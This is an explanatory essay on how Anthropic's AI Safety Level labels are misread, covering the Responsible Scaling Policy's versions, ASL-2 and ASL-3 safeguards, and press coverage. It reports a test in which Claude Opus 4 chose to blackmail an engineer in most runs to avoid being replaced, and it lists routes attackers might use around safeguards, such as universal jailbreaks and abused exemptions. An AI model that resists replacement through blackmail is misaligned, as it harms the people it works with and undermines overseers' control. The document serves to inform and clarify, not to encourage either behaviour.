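# Common misreadings of the AI Safety Level labels on Anthropic's models

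## What AI Safety Levels are and how Claude models came to carry them

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then the most advanced of its Claude language models, and announced that it would run under "AI Safety Level 3", or ASL-3. Every earlier Claude model had run under ASL-2, according to Anthropic's launch post, *Activating ASL3 Protections*. Reports of the launch gave the new label conflicting meanings. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, described tighter security measures around the model. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries—And Triggers a New AI Safety Level* (2025) called ASL-3 a "classification" and took it as a sign of how powerful and potentially dangerous AI systems have become. A launch-day forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, explained that under policies like Anthropic's,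 test results "determine the risk level of the model".

### The policy behind the label

The levels come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company first published in September 2023 and has revised many times since. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and deals with its legal duties in separate documents. The RSP was the first framework of its kind published by an AI company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

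The policy concerns catastrophic risk, which Anthropic defines narrowly. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force in early December 2026, describes it as the risk of the most severe harms from advanced AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Most complaints about chatbots involve much less severe harms. Misinformation, fraud and hateful content come under Anthropic's Usage Policy, its rules for what customers may do with Claude, and no amount of them would by itself move a model from ASL-2 to ASL-3.

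Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had been in force for eight days when Opus 4 came out. It defines an ASL Standard as "a set of technical and operational measures" for training and deploying AI models safely. Each standard has two parts. The Deployment Standard limits misuse by a model's users, including Anthropic's own employees. The Security Standard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a thief could bypass the whole Deployment Standard.

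ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stricter requirements for both security and deployment. The most visible addition was classifier guards, separate language models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous content. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them in some detail.

### Test, compare, apply

Anthropic (2026) called the promises in its original design conditional, or "if-then", commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. Each "if" was a Capability Threshold, a level of dangerous ability that Anthropic described in advance. Version 2.2 had four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for the automation of AI research.

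| Capability Threshold | What a model at the threshold could do | What Anthropic would then apply |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them | The ASL-3 Deployment Standard and the ASL-3 Security Standard |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme | Probably the ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic had not yet written |
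| AI R&D-4 | Do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely | Security at the ASL-3 level, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals nobody intended |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard, and probably a written case as well |

The number in a threshold's name does not always match the number of the standard it requires. A model at AI R&D-4, for example, needed ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. The thresholds also did not cover every danger that the company took seriously. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks in version 2.2, but it committed to keep testing for such abilities and to decide later whether they required more than ASL-2.

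Anthropic first made a rough comparison between each model and the last one that had gone through a full assessment, and ordered a new full assessment if the model was "notably more capable". A model could meet that description in either of two ways. One was a fourfold rise in "Effective Compute", a measure that converts better test results into the extra training computation that would have produced them. The other was six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still ask for it. A Claude model could therefore carry the ASL-2 label based on tests that Anthropic had run on a predecessor.

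In a full assessment, the company had to make the case that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold. Its staff had to work out how an attacker might use the model, test for those uses, and try hard to bring out any dangerous abilities. That included testing versions of the model without the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests, since a refusal can hide an ability. They also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round. Staff put the findings in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it was good enough.

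If it was, the model stayed under ASL-2. If it was not, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would apply the corresponding ASL-3 safeguards and run a further assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. A model could therefore end up under ASL-3 because the tests were inconclusive.

Applying the standard was a separate step. Staff had to show in a Safeguards Report that the ASL-3 measures were in place and adequate, and the same two officials had to approve it. If the company could not do this immediately, it could use interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers or having a weaker model handle certain subjects. If it could not do that either, it had promised to withdraw the model, or to delete the weights if the problem was security. It had also promised to pause training of any model at least as capable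 until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place.

Three releases from 2025 show how Anthropic assigns levels. It judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below CBRN-3 and released it under ASL-2. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so it applied that standard as a precaution, without having found that the model required it. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, had improved only modestly on the CBRN tests and stayed under ASL-2. From that day, Anthropic offered models under two levels. The policy's unchanged text still placed every Anthropic model under ASL-2, because the company decides each model's level separately and does not need to amend the policy to do so.

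### Versions of the policy

Anthropic has changed both the policy and the meaning of "ASL", so the date of any quotation about the levels matters a good deal. The main versions, with the effective dates that Anthropic gives on its policy page and in the policy's own changelog, are these:

- Version 1.0, 19 September 2023: Anthropic introduces AI Safety Levels and uses the term for models as well as for safeguards.
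- Version 2.0, 15 October 2024: Anthropic restricts the term to safeguards and introduces Capability Thresholds.
- Version 2.1, 31 March 2025: Anthropic adds the threshold for help to state weapons programmes and splits the one for AI research in two.
- Version 2.2, 14 May 2025: Anthropic drops sophisticated and state-compromised insiders from the list of thieves whom ASL-3 security must stop.
- Version 3.0, 24 February 2026: Anthropic rewrites the whole policy and stops setting out future safeguards as a ladder of ASLs.
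- Version 3.4, 8 July 2026: Anthropic revises the threshold for automated AI research and several rules about its risk reporting.

Versions 3.1 to 3.3, from April and May 2026, made smaller changes. Anthropic last updated the policy page on 2 December 2026, and the page still lists version 3.4 as current. A new date on the page doesn't necessarily mean a new policy, because Anthropic also posts other notices there, such as a March 2026 update to its procedure for employees to report a breach.

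Version 3.0 made by far the largest change to the RSP. Anthropic had described earlier versions of the RSP as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund report that the new text no longer contains that language. They add that the promise was always weaker than it looked, because a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

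One reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that it had found its thresholds, on which the if-then design depends, "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies had not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the highest security levels alone, and thought the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others continued.

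Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because it dropped the pause commitment. They came to think that honesty about the constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep, though they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

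Version 3.4 still has part of the conditional structure. Anthropic lists thresholds and commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It now presents the more demanding measures, such as security against the most capable attackers, as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following them alone. It still uses ASL labels for the protections on its existing models.

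### Where the labels and the evidence appear

Readers can find the basis for a particular model's label in two kinds of document. Anthropic publishes a system card with a new model, reporting the tests it ran and the safety decisions it made. Since February 2026 it has also published Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months and cover all its publicly available models together, along with some that it uses only internally. In each Risk Report, the company must describe what its models can do, how someone might misuse them or how they might go wrong by themselves, and what protections are in place, and then assess the remaining risk.

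A Risk Report covers more than an ASL label does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, first addresses misalignment in high-stakes settings, roughly the danger that a model with a lot of responsibility works against the people relying on it. The ASL-3 deployment measures of May 2025 were aimed at people who want help with CBRN weapons.

### Six readings of the label

Anthropic now uses an ASL label for the set of protections it applies to a model. Some press reports and commentators have treated the label as a rating of how much harm the model could do. Others take it to mean that testers have established that an ASL-3 model can do some particular dangerous thing. People may also read the number as a score out of four, with ASL-3 one step from the top. Readers who know the biosafety levels of laboratories, which are four sets of practices, equipment and facilities for work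 with biological agents, may think an ASL is a similar containment class. Some people also take "Safety Level 3" as a guarantee that the protections around the model work.

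## Anthropic's present meaning, a set of protections

Anthropic moved the ASL label from models to protections in October 2024, when it replaced the first version of its policy. In the changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that "ASL" now referred to "groups of technical and operational safeguards", and that it "previously also referred to models". Claude could itself be an ASL-2 model before the change, but since then Anthropic has applied the ASL-2 or ASL-3 Standard to it.

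In the glossary of the same version, Anthropic defines the ASL-3 Standard as the higher level of safeguards for a model that it cannot certify as "ASL-2 appropriate". This definition covers cases like Claude Opus 4's, where the tests were inconclusive.

### Why Anthropic changed the definition

In the old usage, "ASL-3" described a kind of model, so a model that qualified on one ground got all the protections for that category. Anthropic wanted to match safeguards to specific abilities "rather than broad model categories". The change allowed thresholds such as AI R&D-4, which required ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

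The same update changed the role of "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to keep copies of itself running without human help. Anthropic had previously treated this ability as an automatic trigger for higher standards, but had since decided that, at the level it first had in mind, the ability did not call for ASL-3. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster work on stronger safeguards, but would not by itself determine which standard a model needed.

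In March 2025 the company also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because Capability Thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be far ahead in one field and ordinary in another, so a single number describes it poorly. A number works better as a label for a set of protections, because Anthropic decides what goes into the set.

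### What ASL-2 and ASL-3 contain

Each standard has an aim for deployment and an aim for security:

| | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment Standard | Make misuse less common | Hold up against people who keep trying to misuse a particular dangerous ability |
| Security Standard | Stop most opportunistic thieves | Protect the weights strongly against most attackers |

ASL-2 already includes many protections. Under version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a description of each significant new model, enforces its Usage Policy, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and runs automated checks for misuse. It also filters the data that customers use to fine-tune a model, gives users a way to report dangerous answers, and pays people who find universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. The security measures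 include supplier reviews, office visitor logs, staff training, and strict rules about where copies of the weights may be kept.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists much the same deployment measures for ASL-2 but gives little detail, because Anthropic thought those models' limited abilities already kept the catastrophic risk low. For ASL-3 models, its argument depends much more on the protections.

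The ASL-3 deployment measures add to the ASL-2 ones. Anthropic designed them after consulting biosecurity specialists, who judged that making such weapons takes a great deal of knowledge and skill and often fails. An AI model would help mainly by answering many questions over a long period, so an attacker would need a jailbreak that kept working throughout a project. Anthropic was most concerned about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field.

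The classifier guards are the main defence against these. Anthropic divided possible uses of Claude into those it would prohibit, those that might be legitimate but were close to dangerous ones, and those that were clearly fine. It generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. An attacker who talks Claude into cooperating still has to get past the classifiers.

Anthropic expected some people to get past the guards, so it uses several other measures to detect when they do. It checks past conversations with slower, more accurate classifiers (offline monitoring), which can show how often the guards miss something and how often they block harmless requests. It also pays outside researchers for jailbreaks through a bug bounty. In February 2026 the bounty offered up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people took part in an average month. Contractors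 also look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. When a jailbreak is found, Anthropic generates many similar attacks and retrains the classifiers on them, aiming to finish within days or weeks.

Some legitimate research closely resembles the work the guards are meant to block, so Anthropic exempts customers it has vetted. According to the February 2026 Risk Report, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. Anthropic also does not require the guards on Claude Gov, a version for people with US security clearances who work on isolated government networks.

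Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls in May 2025. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a set time. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the security team would have a better chance of noticing. Anthropic called these limits preliminary at the time. It also allows only approved software on staff devices and requires outside companies that host its models to have equivalent controls. About 5% of its employees worked on security, at the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need.

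A good deal of ASL-3 therefore lies outside the model, and a thief who copied the weights would leave it behind.

The measures have also changed. In Anthropic's October 2024 plans, offline monitoring was one of four main layers of ASL-3 deployment protection. By February 2026 the company had "de-emphasized this measure" because it found that the results gave it too little to act on. Offline monitoring is missing from the summary of ASL-3 protections in version 3.4, where Anthropic promises "equally or more robust measures over time" but says the specifics may change. Someone who wants to know exactly what "ASL-3" covered on a given date needs the documents from that date.

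### What ASL-3 is aimed at

In its launch post for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that the ASL-3 deployment measures "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN". Within that field, the measures targeted sustained help with a whole weapons project, beyond what a person could already do without a language model. Anthropic was not trying to stop people from looking up single, widely available facts, and gave the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin as an example.

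The classifiers had an even narrower target. The launch post describes them as blocking "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information". A footnote in Anthropic's longer report, published the same month, explains that they initially covered only biological weapons and that Anthropic was considering whether to add some of the other CBRN weapons. A reader who saw only the post could easily have thought the classifiers covered nuclear weapons too.

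Anthropic later narrowed its wider analysis as well. The February 2026 Risk Report covers only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reasoned that the main obstacle to making radiological and nuclear weapons is getting the materials, and that a chatbot's knowledge helps less with that. Among chemical and biological weapons, it gave priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with weapons

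A user might blame ASL-3 when Claude Opus 4 refuses to write an insulting poem about a colleague. The classifier guards are an unlikely cause, because Anthropic trained them to recognise help with biological weapons. The refusal more probably comes from Claude's training to turn down harmful requests, which is part of the ASL-2 baseline and applies to models under both standards. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day under ASL-2, might well have refused too.

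Even if Sonnet 4 had agreed to write the poem, the user would have only weak evidence, because the two models differ in their abilities and in how they respond to requests as well as in their protections. A better test would run the same model with and without the classifiers, which an ordinary user cannot do.

A microbiology student whose question is blocked has more reason to suspect ASL-3. Anthropic accepted from the start that its classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions, though it expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a long commentary on the August 2026 report, describes "draconian classifiers on everything biological" in its discussion of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The description is sweeping and comes without a count of blocked questions, but it does concern biology, which the ASL-3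 safeguards cover. Strictness also varies by model. Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one public model during 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

So the subject of a blocked request is a better clue to why it was blocked than the label is. If the request has nothing to do with biology or chemistry, the first places to look for an explanation are Claude's general training and Anthropic's Usage Policy.

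### Which attackers ASL-3 security covers

The Security Standard covers criminal groups, terrorist organisations, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process the weights. It also covers state-sponsored hackers who use broad methods against many targets at once. It does not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic, about ten other attackers with similar resources, or employees who can get access to the weights.

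Anthropic has given two different reasons for leaving out the strongest attackers. In May 2025, it expected further testing to confirm that a model at this level would add little to the harm these attackers could already do, which would make extra security against them unnecessary. In February 2026, it wrote that defending against them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic was admitting that it did not yet have the necessary security, which is more worrying as the models improve.

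thezvi raised this worry about Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic described in August 2026 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. He objected that the company was "still only taking ASL-3 precautions" with its weights. As a use of the label, this is exactly right. His complaint is that the precautions are too weak for the model, which makes sense only if "ASL-3" is the name of the precautions.

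### ASL labels under version 3

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it kept the term ASL for present levels of protection, "those that we maintain for existing AI models", but stopped using ASLs to define what future models will need. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers the term in a short appendix, "Notes on ASLs", which is still there in version 3.4.

A list of controls written years ahead had turned out to be "overly rigid", so Anthropic now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about a future model, and the attackers that argument should address. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. An outsider can check a list of controls more easily than the quality of an argument.

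Under version 2.2, a model that could substantially improve a state's weapons programme would probably have needed ASL-4 standards. Version 3.4 has a related threshold for models that could stand in for scarce experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons. If a model reached it, Anthropic would apply protections "at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections" to a wider set of uses, and would not need to change the ASL number to do so.

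Anthropic explains most fully why it kept the old terms in appendix 7.6 of its February 2026 Risk Report. It wrote that it still uses them "because it's descriptively useful", although it has dropped some of what earlier policies attached to them. ASL-2 and ASL-3 still correspond to real differences in how Anthropic protects its models. A table elsewhere in the report, under the heading "Deployment safeguards classification", lists Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, and Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 and several older models under ASL-2. Haiku 4.5 came out after Sonnet 4.5, so a newer model does not always have the higher label.

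Appendix 7.6 also defines ASL-3 by what the models could do, describing it as safeguards for models that "could provide meaningful uplift on priority threat models if fully accessible". "Uplift" means help beyond what someone could get without the model. The word "could" has to cover models that Anthropic has been unable to clear as well as any that it believes to be dangerous, because the same report records "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors pose. The description is therefore not a finding that every model under ASL-3 would provide such help.

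### "ASL-3 models" in Anthropic's own documents

Anthropic does not always follow its own definition. One heading in the February 2026 Risk Report is "Risk mitigations for ASL-3 models", and another, a few pages later, is "Risks from models under ASL-3 protections". The shorter form appears even in appendix 7.6. Anthropic had also used "ASL-3 models" in its May 2025 report on the protections, and "ASL-N models" in the changelog for March 2025, five months after it had limited the term to safeguards.

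The habit can reasonably be defended. A business-class passenger is a person in a business-class seat, and nobody takes the phrase as a judgment on the passenger. The Risk Report introduces the two groups as "Models with ASL-3 protections" and "Models with ASL-2 protections", and when it uses the shorthand in appendix 7.6, it explains the distinction as "concrete differences in how we deploy and protect them". Someone who reads the phrase in context is unlikely to misunderstand it.

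Unlike "business-class passenger," though, "ASL-3 model" has changed meaning. It was an official category until October 2024, so the phrase can mean different things in a 2023 document and a 2026 one. A reader who sees only the quoted phrase can't tell which meaning applies.

Claude Opus 4 shows where the older meaning would mislead. When Anthropic released it as an ASL-3 model, the company said that it might return the model to ASL-2 if further tests showed that it had not crossed the threshold. The label would then have changed without any change to the model's weights or abilities. A reader who assumes that every ASL-3 model has the same protections would also misunderstand Claude Gov. Anthropic gives a derived model the same designation as the model it comes from, so the Claude Gov model built on Sonnet 4.5 counts as ASL-3 even though the classifier guards are optional. The standard permits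 this because it allows other controls for trusted users.

The related shorthand "ASL-3 threshold" is more misleading. In a table of test results in the Risk Report, Anthropic uses it for an uplift of 2.8 times in one trial. Claude Opus 4 scored only 2.53, but Anthropic still protects it under ASL-3. A reader could fairly conclude from the term that a model earns the ASL-3 label by reaching the threshold score. "Model under ASL-3 protections" is only two words longer than "ASL-3 model" and would be worth using whenever the phrase might be quoted alone.

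Anthropic's more recent wording distinguishes more clearly between a model's capabilities and its protections. Its August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted by The Next Web, refers to "CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is apparently the first of Anthropic's two chemical and biological threat models, which concerns known weapons. On its Transparency Hub, where it summarises its safety testing, Anthropic says it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". That sentence names the capability separately from the protections, and "treating it as" leaves open whether Sonnet 5.5 has the capability.

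## The label read as a danger rating

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The next day, the Axios article *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* reported that Anthropic considered the model so powerful that it was classifying it as a Level 3, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk.'" On this reading, an ASL works like a hurricane category, and a higher number means people should expect more harm.

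Other reporters wrote much the same. Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, described models in the third level as "powerful enough to pose significant risks". Crouse wrote of "level 3 risks". Both also reported that Anthropic had applied the standard as a precaution, and Nolan added that the company had not ruled out that Opus 4 belonged under ASL-2. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if ASL-3 is a rating for models that pose significant risks, Anthropic could not have given it to Opus 4 before deciding whether the model posed them.

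### The source of "significantly higher risk"

Axios put the phrase in quotation marks but gave no source. The obvious candidate is Anthropic's September 2023 announcement of its policy. The phrase does not appear in the announcement's text, but it may come from a chart on the same page. Anthropic used similar wording in the first version of the policy, where it defined an ASL-3 model partly by "Capabilities that significantly increase risk of misuse catastrophe".

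Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quoted a similar phrase that week from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. He said that Opus 4 had performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search and earlier models in trials that measured how much a model could help a novice trying to make a bioweapon. The phrase describes scores from trials of a model without its safeguards.

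Both of these possible sources give a baseline. Anthropic's 2023 policy measured the increase in risk against what people could already get from search engines and textbooks, and Kaplan named Google and older models. Axios's sentence gives no baseline and comes just after the news that Anthropic was using Level 3 "for the first time", so most readers would probably take "higher" to mean higher than earlier Claude models, as people actually use them.

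The same Axios story reported that Anthropic's executives insisted the model was safe after the company's fixes. That is consistent with the model posing significantly higher risk, if that means the risk it would pose without protections.

Outlets that repeated the story left out this clue. The Post Millennial's *Anthropic's new AI bot can deceive, blackmail humans, deemed 'significantly higher risk'* credited Axios, moved the phrase into the headline and omitted the executives' assurance. The American Bazaar, whose wording follows Axios's closely, wrote that Anthropic had classified the model as "a level three risk". This turned the number Axios had used for the model's classification into a measure of the size of the risk.

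### What Anthropic wrote in 2023

People who read the label as a danger rating can point to Anthropic's own words. When it introduced the policy, Anthropic (2023) offered a "very abbreviated summary" of the levels:

- ASL-1 refers to systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a language model from 2018 or a program that only plays chess.
- ASL-2 refers to systems with early signs of dangerous abilities. They might give instructions for a bioweapon, for example, but the instructions are too unreliable to be useful or add nothing to what a search engine could find. Anthropic put Claude here.
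- ASL-3 refers to systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with search engines or textbooks, or that have low-level autonomous abilities.
- ASL-4 and higher levels did not yet have a definition, but Anthropic expected them to involve a much greater potential for misuse and autonomy.

Every line of Anthropic's summary is about systems and the harm they might do, and none mentions protections, so anyone who took it for a danger rating was reading it as written.

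Anthropic was more careful in the full policy, explaining in a footnote that it intended "ASL-N" to "primarily refer to a specific set of safety measures", and that calling a model ASL-3 was a useful colloquialism. So the present meaning was there from the start, but many more people will have read the summary than a footnote in a long document.

Even the 2023 levels are limited as a danger rating. According to another footnote, Anthropic defined them by the risk a model adds to a baseline, so a model's level could fall without any change to the model. If defences against biological attacks improved, or dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere, a model that had needed ASL-3 measures might go back to ASL-2. Anthropic left other companies' language models out of the baseline because it did not want one developer's dangerous product to excuse another's.

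The one-line descriptions spread quickly. Anthropic repeated them in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to a request from the UK government. By October 2023 they had also appeared in *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023), a proposal for regulating AI from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The figure used the levels as grades in a licensing system. It put the ASL-3 description under the heading "Potential for major harm", tied it to 10²⁶ operations of training computation, and proposed that national authorities approve a developer's safety plan in advance.

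Researchers used the level descriptions in a similar way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) reproduced them as a classification of AI systems and used that classification throughout. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) explained that Anthropic bases the levels on "the level of risk posed by AI systems". Both papers date from May 2024, five months before Anthropic restricted the term "AI Safety Level" to safeguards, so neither was out of date when it was published.

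Pastor's 2025 launch coverage, *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, used the 2023 wording to describe ASL-3 as standards for systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse". Pastor then listed all the levels from the 2023 summary, which was no longer in force. The list said that current language models, "including Claude", appeared to fall under ASL-2, even though the article was about the first Claude model that Anthropic had put under ASL-3.

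The mistake is understandable because Anthropic's announcement offers a short definition that a reporter can quote, while the definition in force at the launch was in the policy itself, in more technical language. The announcement was still online in November 2026, with no note that the company had since changed what the levels mean. Anthropic could have prevented much confusion by adding one line at the top of the page.

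A small wording change would also have helped. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans 2025 Edition* (2025), a comparison of company policies, reused the old descriptions but introduced them as the abilities "that would require each ASL". Where Anthropic wrote that ASL-2 "refers to" certain systems, the comparison uses "is for". This turns a description of the systems into a statement of when the protections apply, which is close to what Anthropic means now.

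### The blackmail stories

Many people first saw the term "ASL-3" in a story about blackmail. In a test from Anthropic's Opus 4 system card, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails suggesting that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Testers also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. According to Nolan, the testers had left it only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reported that it chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when told that the new system would have similar values.

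Some reports gave the blackmail test as the reason for the label. Pastor described the test, then wrote, "In response, Anthropic reinforced safeguards and activated ASL-3 protocols". The Post Millennial wrote that the ranking "came after testing revealed a series of concerning behaviors" and did not mention Anthropic's concern about weapons. The Decoder also opened by linking Anthropic's caution to the blackmail and to escape attempts, but its second paragraph correctly explained that the ASL-3 safeguards concern CBRN weapons.

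Axios put the blackmail in its headline, but its article said the Level 3 ranking was "largely" about the model's ability to help people make nuclear and biological weapons. It then introduced the blackmail as one of several "other troubling behaviors". The Post Millennial merged the ranking and the blackmail when it shortened the story.

Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. It wrote that it had anticipated this step when it launched the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. A model with the same CBRN test results would have had the same label even if it behaved perfectly, and Anthropic would have had no reason to apply the new deployment measures to a model that blackmailed engineers but knew little biology.

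The protections would also be an odd response to blackmail. The classifier guards would not stop a blackmail email about an affair. The limits on outgoing data might slow down a model that tried to copy its own weights, but Anthropic presented them as a defence against thieves.

The 2023 wording may also have made this mistake easier. Its description of ASL-3 ends with "low-level autonomous capabilities", and a reader who had just heard about escape attempts could think Opus 4 qualified for that reason. Anthropic's first policy tested for those abilities with tasks that measured whether a model could keep itself running without human help, and a model had to succeed at about half of them to qualify. The blackmail scenario instead tested what Opus 4 was inclined to do under pressure. By May 2025, Anthropic also no longer treated the ability to run without human help as an automatic trigger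 for ASL-3.

### Risk before and after protections

A more careful reader might accept that ASL-3 concerns weapons and still take it to mean that a model is more dangerous in that respect. This could mean either that the model could do great harm if anyone could use it without restrictions, or that it is dangerous as Anthropic actually runs it, with the protections on.

Some invented numbers show how much these can differ. Suppose we could measure the risk a model adds each year in units, and that protections remove a fixed share of it. The remaining risk is the risk without protections multiplied by the share they don't remove.

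| Invented example | Risk with no protections | Share removed by protections | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, under ASL-2 | 2 units | 50% | 1 unit |
| Model B, under ASL-3, if the protections work very well | 200 units | 99.9% | 0.2 units |
| Model B, under ASL-3, if they work less well | 200 units | 95% | 10 units |

Without protections, Model B is a hundred times as dangerous as Model A. With them, it could be a fifth as dangerous as Model A or ten times as dangerous, depending on how well they work. The two models are equally dangerous if Model B's protections remove 99.5% of its risk. Each model's label is the same in every case, so we can't use the labels to judge which model poses more risk after protections.

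Protections that block 99% of attempts could remove much less than 99% of the risk. The attackers who get past them are likely to be the more skilled and persistent ones, and they may also be more likely to succeed with a weapon.

Reading the label as a danger rating is partly right, because the label reflects something about the unprotected model. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it keeps a model under ASL-3 when it believes that access to the model "could credibly increase risk appreciably". On the whole, Anthropic would therefore worry more about ASL-3 models than about others if the protections disappeared.

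Even for unprotected models, though, the label is a crude danger rating, of little use for comparing models at least as capable as Opus 4. Since the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 for every model with similar or greater general capabilities. Opus 4 and the more capable Opus 4.6 therefore have the same label, and so would a model far more capable than either unless Anthropic introduced a stricter standard.

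### The risk ratings that Anthropic publishes

Anthropic does rate danger, but it does so in its Risk Reports and in words. Each rating belongs to a type of threat and covers all the company's models together. The February 2026 report gave four:

| Threat | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model with access to an organisation's systems sabotages its work or decisions | Very low but not negligible |
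| AI automates research and development and speeds it up dangerously | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups use AI to obtain known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups use AI to create new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The ASL-3 deployment measures are mainly meant to address the threat in the third row. Anthropic's most capable model at the time, Opus 4.6, was under ASL-3. The rating for this threat, "very low but not negligible", makes sense as a rating of the risk that remains after the protections. It would be strange if the label meant that a model posed significantly higher risk in use.

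Anthropic said the low rating applied both to the risk its models added to that from other developers' systems and to the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. The first standard is easier to meet, because a model adds little risk if a competitor already offers the same help. Claiming to meet the second meant that the low rating did not depend on competitors' models being just as dangerous.

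The report discusses the models under each standard separately but does not give either group its own rating. Anthropic believes models under ASL-2 contribute little catastrophic risk because they could not help an attacker much "even if fully accessible".

For models under ASL-3, Anthropic thought the most likely route to misuse was that an attacker would find a universal jailbreak through an ordinary internet search and use it for months. It believed this "would be a very significant threat model" without its safeguards, because jailbreaks that defeat most models' refusals are widely known. Since launching its upgraded classifier guards in May 2025, Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak that worked against them.

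Anthropic then considered other routes. An attacker might discover a jailbreak privately, buy one, abuse a trusted customer's exemption, steal the weights, or piece together an answer from questions that look harmless. Anthropic thought most of these unlikely, but it called a privately discovered jailbreak "plausible" and would not call the abuse of an exemption implausible.

Anthropic doesn't say whether its ASL-2 or ASL-3 models leave more risk. My invented Model B could leave more or less risk than Model A, and the report has no figures that would settle the question for the real models. But all the routes that Anthropic examined in detail involve the ASL-3 models, and it thought the ASL-2 models could offer little help to anyone, so the ASL-3 models probably account for most of the risk that it called "not negligible".

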